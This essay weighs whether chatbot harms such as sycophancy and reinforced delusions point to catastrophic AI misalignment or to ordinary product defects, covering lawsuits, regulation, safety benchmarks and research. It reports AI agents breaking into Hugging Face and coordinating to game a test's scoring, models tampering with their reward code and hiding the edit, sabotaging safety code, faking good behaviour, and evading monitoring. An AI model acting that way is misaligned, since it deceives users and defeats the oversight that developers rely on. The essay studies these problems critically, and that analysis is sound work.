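Nothing in the chatbot cases looks like an AI carrying out a plan, and even Yudkowsky and Soares concede that ChatGPT does not seem strategic about causing psychosis. If a chatbot has anything like an aim, that aim seems to last only as long as the conversation. Memory features carry facts about the user into later conversations, but they don't give the chatbot a lasting goal of its own. GPT-4o also did nothing to stop OpenAI from retiring it.

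The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six kinds of troubling AI behavior, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and driving users to delusion, and attributes them to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. In their comparison, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison people, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

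People flatter each other, but hardly anyone with nothing to gain would spend 300 hours convincing a stranger that he had broken the internet's encryption. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that when AI systems go wrong, they usually don't do so the way a person would. Even humanlike drives would not be very comforting. One reader commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

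A stronger reply is that other AI systems do plan. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. CNN (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests.

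AI systems can now coordinate and break rules in pursuit of a score, but the evidence for this comes from the agents, not the chatbots. Someone could be alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face and still think the chatbot cases are no evidence about the risk of catastrophe. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that the same fault in training produced both.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to cope even with AI systems that deceive them. They call deception an engineering problem, though an important one, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help catch it. They also argue that organizations don't give important decisions to unproven systems. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long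 before they trusted it with anything bigger.

The chatbot cases are a problem for this last argument. Nobody had to show that ChatGPT was a safe confidant before millions of people started confiding in it. The safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor describe depends on an organization deciding when a system is ready for a serious job, but here each user decided alone. They wrote in April 2025 that nobody had yet seen AI adopted rapidly for consequential tasks. Telling a chatbot about plans for suicide is consequential too, though they were probably thinking of hospitals and banks.

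### Social media and slot machines

Slot machines pay out at unpredictable intervals, which keeps some people playing until they have lost their savings, though most players lose only a little. The pattern alleged against chatbots is much the same, in that a company maximizes something it can measure and most customers are fine, but a minority suffer badly. People generally did not take the harm from slot machines as evidence that technology was about to wipe out humanity.

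Social media is a closer comparison because its algorithms also learn from what users do. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King, a policy researcher at Stanford, says that Instagram and Facebook were "optimized for maximum engagement and profitability." Families make a similar claim about ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix found that the October complaints against OpenAI closely resembled the earlier ones against social media companies, with sycophancy and imitated emotion as the new ways to build dependence.

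Tobacco may be an even better example of how companies can hurt their customers on a vast scale without misaligned AI, because it did far more damage and involved no algorithm. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, recalls that almost every American state sued the industry in the 1990s. The settlements cost hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how companies sold cigarettes.

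Some people in the field accept the comparison with social media but draw the opposite conclusion, that social media is an earlier case of the same failure. Sam Altman has called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs," and Russell uses them as a warning about far more capable systems. Few people thought of social media as a step toward extinction at the time, but that does not prove that it wasn't one.

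Unlike a slot machine, which will never be able to do anything but offer gambling, the kind of model that comforts a lonely person also writes software and runs agents, and its successors will be more capable. This seems to be the right reply to the comparison, but it depends entirely on what the models can do, so it would give people almost as much reason to worry about AI if no chatbot had ever hurt anyone.

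Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators acted slowly on social media partly because harms were so hard to trace to the product. When a vehicle crashes, people can often find out what failed, while research on the effects of social media is still inconclusive. Chatbots are somewhere in between, because a log records every word the chatbot wrote to a person but not what the person would have done without it.

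### Have the usual remedies been tried?

Companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite examples including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation, and argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies pay for poor safety. They think self-driving cars show that a market can even reward caution. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful of four companies, had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

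The chatbot market has been less encouraging. Some users disliked GPT-5 because it was less validating. Passengers can recognize a crash, but users may think a chatbot is working well when it has just confirmed their delusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say markets often fail when customers can't judge safety, so by their reasoning chatbots are a good candidate for regulation.

Lawmakers, regulators and companies have all taken steps since 2025.

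| Measure | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | September 2025 | Orders seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children |
| New York's companion law | In force from November 2025 | Requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help, and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person |
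| Character.AI's limits on minors | November 2025 | Bars users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | In force from January 2026 | Requires a protocol for suicidal users, gives known minors a reminder to take a break every three hours, and lets injured people sue |
| OpenAI's teen protections | September 2025 to August 2026 | Add parental controls, age prediction and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |

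Most of these measures do not address how the model is trained. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed that requirement, which was the part of the bill that came closest to regulating what a company optimizes.

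Character.AI's limits were the most drastic step, and imposing them didn't require understanding the model. But they protect only users the company can identify as under 18, not adults like Brooks. OpenAI's approach also depends on identifying young users. The company said it had built age prediction and banned advertising aimed at children because "kids should be treated like kids" (Condon, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, has stricter guardrails and more parental controls.

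There seem to be no public figures on whether any of these measures has reduced suicides, delusions or dependence. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is a study, so it cannot impose penalties by itself. Starting in July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report to the state how often they referred users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users. More referrals could mean better detection or more people in crisis. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times before he died by suicide.

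Someone can see AI as "normal technology" and still support regulating chatbots. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws about the harms of existing AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also clarify that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable."

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give AI even more weight in the more recent *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect slower change in people and organizations to limit how fast it transforms society. They want many kinds of defense against its risks, of which alignment is only one, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand the problems AI causes. For chatbots, resilience might include psychiatrists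 who ask new patients about ChatGPT, or friends who can recognize a spiral. These defenses would help even if no developer managed to train chatbots not to flatter users.

### What the states could copy from the Meta settlement

The most ambitious use of the familiar remedies so far is against social media. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland over alleged harms to children. Less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. According to Bansal and Hendrix, Meta must restrict teenagers' access at night, limit their daily time on its apps, hide "like" counts from them by default, and let them switch to a feed that isn't personalized. Within a year, it must also tell children, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

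The terms require Meta to give an independent auditor access to its staff, raw data and internal documents. An auditor with the same access to OpenAI could find out whether the company had rewarded engagement. But the auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta, and Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. A similar audit of a chatbot company might therefore protect users while researchers learn nothing about why the models behave as they do.

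The other useful term deals with competition. About $5 billion of the total depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta must also tighten its own limits. A company that protects teenagers when its rivals don't may lose them to those rivals, and a chatbot company that cuts back on flattery runs the same risk.

Critics of the settlement say it leaves the basic design unchanged. It doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the feed never ends. Meetali Jain, whose group Tech Justice Law also represents families suing OpenAI, objected that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and does too little about "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms." A settlement with OpenAI could have the same weakness if it required age checks and break reminders but let the company keep rewarding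 its models for whatever responses users liked.

Even a much better settlement would address only part of the argument for expecting a catastrophe. The usual remedies work because people can notice a harm, complain about it and make the company change the product. Barnett and colleagues argue that this process made cars, planes and electricity safer, and that it has also made language models much easier to control. They expect AI to pass through a long middle period in which it can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare AI in this period to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say people would notice and correct problems during this period.

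Yudkowsky and Soares reply that correction has to succeed before an AI becomes powerful enough to prevent it, because there would be no second try. The speed of progress also matters. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. Megan Garcia's lawsuit took more than 14 months to reach a settlement in principle and ended without a finding. A remedy that slow may be adequate for a product whose faults change little from year to year, but not for one that changes every few months.

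### Rogue agents in the same complaints

The October 2026 suits combine concerns about consumer safety and catastrophe. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the states say that OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies and government systems. Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. The states want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give certain assurances about them.

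Attorneys general can already use consumer-protection law, though it is an unusual tool for preventing the collapse of civilization. After the attack, a group of them wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely.

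Despite his views on catastrophe, Narayanan has said that fully automated self-improvement is arguably a much better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. He wants people to stay involved at enough points in AI research to keep control of it. So he and the states share the same worry, and neither needs the chatbot harms to justify it.

### Evidence that both readings predict

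All four arguments give ordinary reasons to expect chatbots to hurt people, which leads to a more general objection. An observation supports a theory only to the extent that it is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. If the misalignment and consumer-safety readings both predict the harms, then the harms provide little evidence for one over the other.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that someone is 10% confident that today's training methods would make a far more capable AI catastrophically dangerous. If that claim is true, harms like these were very likely to appear by now, say 95% likely. If it is false, they were still likely, because companies wanted to please users, models imitate the fiction they learn from, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, some of them very ill. Call that 80%. Bayes' theorem then gives the person's new confidence:

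(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815 = 11.7%

The deaths in these cases are terrible, but their severity does not affect the strength of the evidence. That depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the person's confidence rises by less than two percentage points.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on the harms having persisted while developers tried to stop them. This is harder to explain if the problem is ordinary, because a company that sincerely tries to fix an ordinary fault usually succeeds. Suppose that persistence despite sincere efforts was 90% likely if the claim about catastrophe is true and 45% likely if it is false. The same person's confidence in the claim would then rise from 10% to 18.2%.

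However, it is unclear how sincerely OpenAI was trying to prevent harm in the spring and summer of 2025. If a company isn't really trying, its chatbots will probably go on causing harm, so we can assume a 95% chance of continued harm under either reading. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the efforts were sincere should, for each reading, average the probabilities of continued harm with and without sincere efforts.

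| What the person learns | How likely if the claim is true | How likely if it is false | 10% confidence becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots harmed vulnerable users | 0.95 | 0.80 | 11.7% |
| The harms persisted despite sincere efforts | 0.90 | 0.45 | 18.2% |
| The harms persisted, with an even chance that the efforts were sincere | 0.925 | 0.70 | 12.8% |

Chatbot harms are stronger evidence about misaligned AI if the company sincerely tried to prevent them, and doubt about its sincerity removes most of that extra weight. Evidence that OpenAI was indifferent would therefore weaken one of the better arguments for seeing these harms as a precursor to misaligned AI. This makes the argument that companies got the behavior they trained for more important than it might seem.

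The objection also limits what skeptics can claim. If the harms barely help us choose between the precursor and consumer-safety readings, Barnett and colleagues can't treat them as much of a reason for optimism.

The eight suits in the lawyers' motion to coordinate all concern GPT-4o, so the later cases add very little evidence to the first. Someone who already knows that GPT-4o flattered one deluded user should expect it to have flattered others, whether or not advanced AI will be catastrophic. Similarly, if eight cars of the same model crash because of the same faulty brake, the crashes are evidence of one defect. The suits also share lawyers, which makes them even less independent. If each suit did count as a separate piece of evidence with the ratio of 1.2 from the first calculation, together they would raise the person's confidence from 10% to about 30%.

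More cases help answer other questions, such as how many people the product has hurt and whether it behaves this way reliably. For the question about catastrophe, a few cases from companies that train their models differently would be stronger evidence than a hundred from GPT-4o. The New York Times test, in which Claude and Gemini also went along with Brooks's theory, provides some evidence of this kind, though all three companies train on much of the same human writing.

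## Have the fixes worked, and does the failure spread?

If an ordinary product defect causes these harms, a company that works on it should be able to remove it completely. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the delusions to become rarer, but in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they predict that new kinds of strange behavior will appear as the old ones disappear.

A falling rate of harm therefore does little to decide between the two readings. It would be more informative to know whether the improvement holds in conditions the developer did not train for, such as a weeks-long conversation. It would also help to know whether training that makes a model flatter people makes it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging a programming task.

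### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. By August it had one, and it reported that the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 not to agree too readily, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. The test used prompts designed to elicit flattery, so these are not the rates in ordinary use. OpenAI also said that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

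GPT-5 still did badly with people who seemed to be losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version with the October 3 update by the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Subject of the test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
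| Self-harm, where the user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, where the user wants instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Some of this improvement probably came from the choice of test cases. OpenAI selected cases that its existing models had handled badly, so a different model might well have scored better even if it was no safer overall.

The measured improvement also depends on who grades the replies. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and used them both to train the model and to track its progress. A model trained to follow a guide should score well against that guide, even if the guide is wrong in places. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, though they compared the update with GPT-4o, not the August version. They judged that it gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in difficult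 conversations about psychosis and other mental health problems, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. The experts agreed about a reply only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could have satisfied all of them.

The update's effects were quite narrow. Scores rose by 65 points for delusions and 47 for emotional reliance, but by less than 13 points in every other category. On a test of short factual questions, the new version made up answers slightly more often than the old one (52% against 49%). OpenAI had taught the model not to affirm a frightened user's belief that aircraft were stealing his thoughts, but had not made it more truthful in general. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a fix to be this narrow, but so would anyone who thinks the update repaired one faulty part.

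### Results for newer models

OpenAI now tests for delusions and emotional reliance before it releases a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18 and in conversations where no single message reveals that a user may harm themselves or others. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests, graders and policies keep changing. So we can't work out from them how much safer Astra is than the GPT-5 of August 2025.

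Anthropic's published results for single messages differ greatly from those for whole conversations. The table shows the share of responses about suicide and self-harm that were appropriate, as reported in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a company gives the model before the conversation starts, and claude.ai is Anthropic's own chatbot site.

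| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, with claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |

In the conversation tests, Anthropic's experts specify a user's character and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The evaluated model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout, so its score is lower partly because each conversation gives it more chances to fail. But if each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would pass 87% of the time, and it would take about 73 replies to bring the pass rate down to 60%. Something else must be making the conversations harder, probably the simulated user's persistence.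 Anthropic's reviewers noticed across several subjects that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

The margins of error are as wide as 14 points, so the differences between these models mean little. The effect of the system prompt is much clearer. Before launch, reviewers found that Fable 5.1 tended to acknowledge that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, even while discouraging it. Anthropic added an instruction against this to claude.ai's system prompt, which partly solved the problem.

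A patch like this is a good way to protect people who use claude.ai. But the underlying model keeps the tendency, and a company that builds its own companion chatbot on it has to write its own instructions. Anthropic encourages such developers to add similar protections. The next model, Claude Opus 5.5, showed no obvious improvement. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), also from September, describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

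### How outsiders test for delusion reinforcement

Companies choose which of their own results to publish, so independent tests are a useful check. Researchers in London built one of the first, psychosis-bench, which has 16 scenarios in which a user becomes steadily more deluded over 12 messages. The user states the delusion openly in half of the scenarios and only hints at it in the others. An AI judge gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it confirms the delusion and one for how far it helps with a harmful request. The judge also records whether the chatbot suggested getting help. All eight models the researchers tested in 2025 went along with delusions at least some of the time.

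McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* repeated one scenario in April 2026 with newer versions of the best and worst models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 soon refused to continue, gave a crisis line, and asked whether the user could call anyone in the next few minutes. Gemini 3, in its fast mode, helped plan the dangerous act the scenario led up to and gave tips on filming it. This was only one conversation with each chatbot, but the worst model's successor still failed a test that researchers had published the year before.

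The user messages in psychosis-bench are the same whatever the chatbot replies. Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech, instead has a second AI model play the user, so the conversation can develop. Each of its 30 opening messages, on subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and the user's own grand theories, starts a 20-turn conversation. A judge model checks each reply for nine kinds of behavior, some bad, such as sycophancy and delusion reinforcement, and some good, such as disagreeing with the user or calming things down. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic on this test than GPT-4o.

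Spiral-Bench tests models through an API, which programmers use to send messages from their own software. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether the results also hold for ChatGPT as the public uses it. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies. They did this for 14 opening messages with each model and ran the same conversations through the API.

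In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o behaved badly three times as much as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 showed only slightly more of the good behavior, and it rarely pushed back. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat window. GPT-5 behaved worse in the chat window than through the API, but the difference was smaller. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. A published score may therefore not apply to the product people use, or may be out of date within weeks.

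### What short tests miss

Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. A test of 12 or 20 turns can reproduce only the beginning of a conversation like his. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots claimed to be sentient or declared romantic interest much more often in longer conversations.

The same group has since built a test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), from 589 excerpts of the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. At each user message, they gave a newer model the conversation so far and asked it for the next reply. A judge model then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion.

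Delusion-related behavior fell from 50.3% of replies in GPT-4o to 15.6% in GPT-5.4, a much newer model. But the rate was 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, so part of this large improvement only reversed an earlier increase. Sycophancy in GPT-5.4 only returned to GPT-4 Turbo's level of about 21%. This history suggests that something OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o caused much of the problem, as we would expect under the consumer-safety reading.

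The comparison is also unfair to GPT-4o. Most of the excerpts came from its own conversations, and the researchers chose them because the chatbot had behaved badly. In the original logs, 86.2% of the replies showed delusion-related behavior. GPT-4o did much better when it answered again in the test, though part of that difference may come from ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which the test leaves out.

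Other companies' results were mixed, and newer and larger models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to behave as though it had a close relationship with the user (27.0% against 13.6%). Grok 4.20, run without its reasoning mode, facilitated harm in 11.6% of its replies in the relevant excerpts, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues then tested the effect of length by giving models more of the original conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% with another 350 messages. Longer conversations contain more bad replies for a model to imitate, but after the researchers adjusted for this, every 100 extra messages still added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusion-related behavior.

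They also read the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5, which often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval also gave respectable-sounding reasons for bad replies, but nobody has shown that the two kinds of justification have the same cause.

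Tests that use simulated people have another weakness. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users reveal more about themselves, are easier to satisfy and praise the chatbot more than real users do. A real person in trouble may mention it only once, while asking about something else. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that danger signs can be subtle or spread across many messages, and called recognizing them "a difficult, long-term challenge."

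A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to end the cycle of finding and fixing failures one at a time, because developers would then see only the behavior they were looking for. OpenAI says that Astra's awareness of being evaluated limits what its good alignment results can show. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, mostly in tests that told it to evade monitoring. There is no sign that any model has learned to be kind to distressed users only when somebody is checking. But as models get better at recognizing tests, good scores will be weaker evidence that they are safe.

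All of these tests grade chatbots' replies. They cannot tell us whether fewer people are becoming deluded or dying.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI could have protected users from GPT-4o by withdrawing it, and it tried to withdraw the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were furious. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Just over 24 hours after OpenAI had said GPT-4o was going, Sam Altman announced that it would return, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*.

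OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, so that it would say things like "good question" and "great start" more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company said its tests showed no increase in flattery. That depends on what counts as flattery, since users can't learn much about their question from a compliment that the model gives to nearly everyone.

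In September OpenAI tried a compromise in which ChatGPT could switch to a more careful model for a single message when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, then switch back. Nick Turley, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), acknowledged "strong reactions" from users and said that ChatGPT would tell them which model was active if they asked. People who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional conversations were the most likely to notice the switch.

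OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them petitioned OpenAI to keep the model, under the slogan "Keep4o," and described it as a friend or partner. OpenAI retired several other models the same day, and none inspired a comparable campaign.

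GPT-4o became harder to withdraw after people grew attached to it. OpenAI took three days to begin withdrawing the April 2025 update, which many users found irritating, but about six months to retire GPT-4o after first trying to. More than three months before that retirement, OpenAI had published the clinicians' finding that its newer model gave far fewer undesirable replies.

GPT-4o had learned to write in a way that many people loved, and those people complained when it disappeared. Nothing in this history suggests that it was trying to survive. Customer outrage can bring back a product that did nothing to resist its withdrawal, as when Coca-Cola restored its old recipe in 1985, less than three months after replacing it.

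But if companies keep the models that users are attached to and drop the others, the traits that produce attachment will tend to last, even if no model intends this. The traits can also pass to later models. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had helped shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This fits Christiano's slower scenario, in which people lose control through many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

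OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o. The delay would be more worrying if most people, or a government, depended on the model.

### Does flattery lead to worse behavior?

If the same training that produces flattery also produced sabotage or deception, the chatbot cases would be much stronger evidence about catastrophe. Researchers have shown that one kind of bad behavior can lead to another, but mostly in models that learned to cheat on tasks.

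*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid, Barez and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early experiment, trained a model on a series of tasks where it could earn reward dishonestly, with the cheating becoming more serious at each stage. The model first learned to agree with a user's political views, and later to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then put it in a new situation where it could edit the program that calculated its own reward.

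The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. When the researchers trained the model to stop flattering people and cheating on the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop completely.

That last result supports the worry that fixing a symptom can leave the underlying problem in place. But the tampering was rare, at about 1 trial in 730, and the model's training had included several kinds of cheating much closer to tampering than flattery is. The experiment does not show that a model trained only to agree with people would ever edit its own reward.

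In November 2025 Anthropic published a more realistic experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues). The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where the cheats would work. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. It became more likely to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake good behavior. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

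The researchers gave the model ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. It then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on some tasks it carried out as an agent. A company that tested the model only in conversation could easily have concluded that the problem was gone.

They also found a simple remedy. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model kept cheating but became much less misaligned in other ways. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to break rules in general, but if cheating is allowed, the model learns only to cheat because it isn't breaking a rule.

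It is hard to know what this implies for flattery. Users often invite praise, so a model might learn to flatter them without learning that it is doing anything wrong, and the habit might not spread. But if a model is rewarded for doing what it would describe as wrong, such as feeding someone's psychosis, flattery might spread the way cheating does.

Neither experiment rewarded engagement or the approval of real users. The first stage of *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* came closest, since it rewarded agreement with a user, but the later stages had nothing to do with pleasing anyone. Anthropic's experiment rewarded the model for passing programming tests.

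Williams and colleagues did train models on approval, though from simulated users. Their attempts to prevent the harm sometimes produced subtler manipulation, but the manipulation stayed within the setting where they had trained the model. The trained models also scored normally on standard tests, but this is only weak evidence that the failure doesn't spread, because those tests would not have detected sabotage.

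Results from deployed models don't settle the question either. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling emotional reliance in teenagers and at staying within its authority as an agent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. We would expect flattery and sabotage to decline together if they had a common cause, but they could also have done so because OpenAI worked on both problems.

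A direct test would be fairly easy for a large AI company. It could train three copies of one model, rewarding one for user approval, one for return visits and one for neither. It could then compare how often each copy lied about its work, exceeded its permissions or interfered with monitoring. OpenAI may not need to train anything new if it still has both HH (the version of GPT-4o it withdrew in April 2025) and its predecessor. If HH behaved worse than its predecessor on programming tasks that had nothing to do with pleasing people, that would be the first good evidence that the flattery was part of a wider failure.
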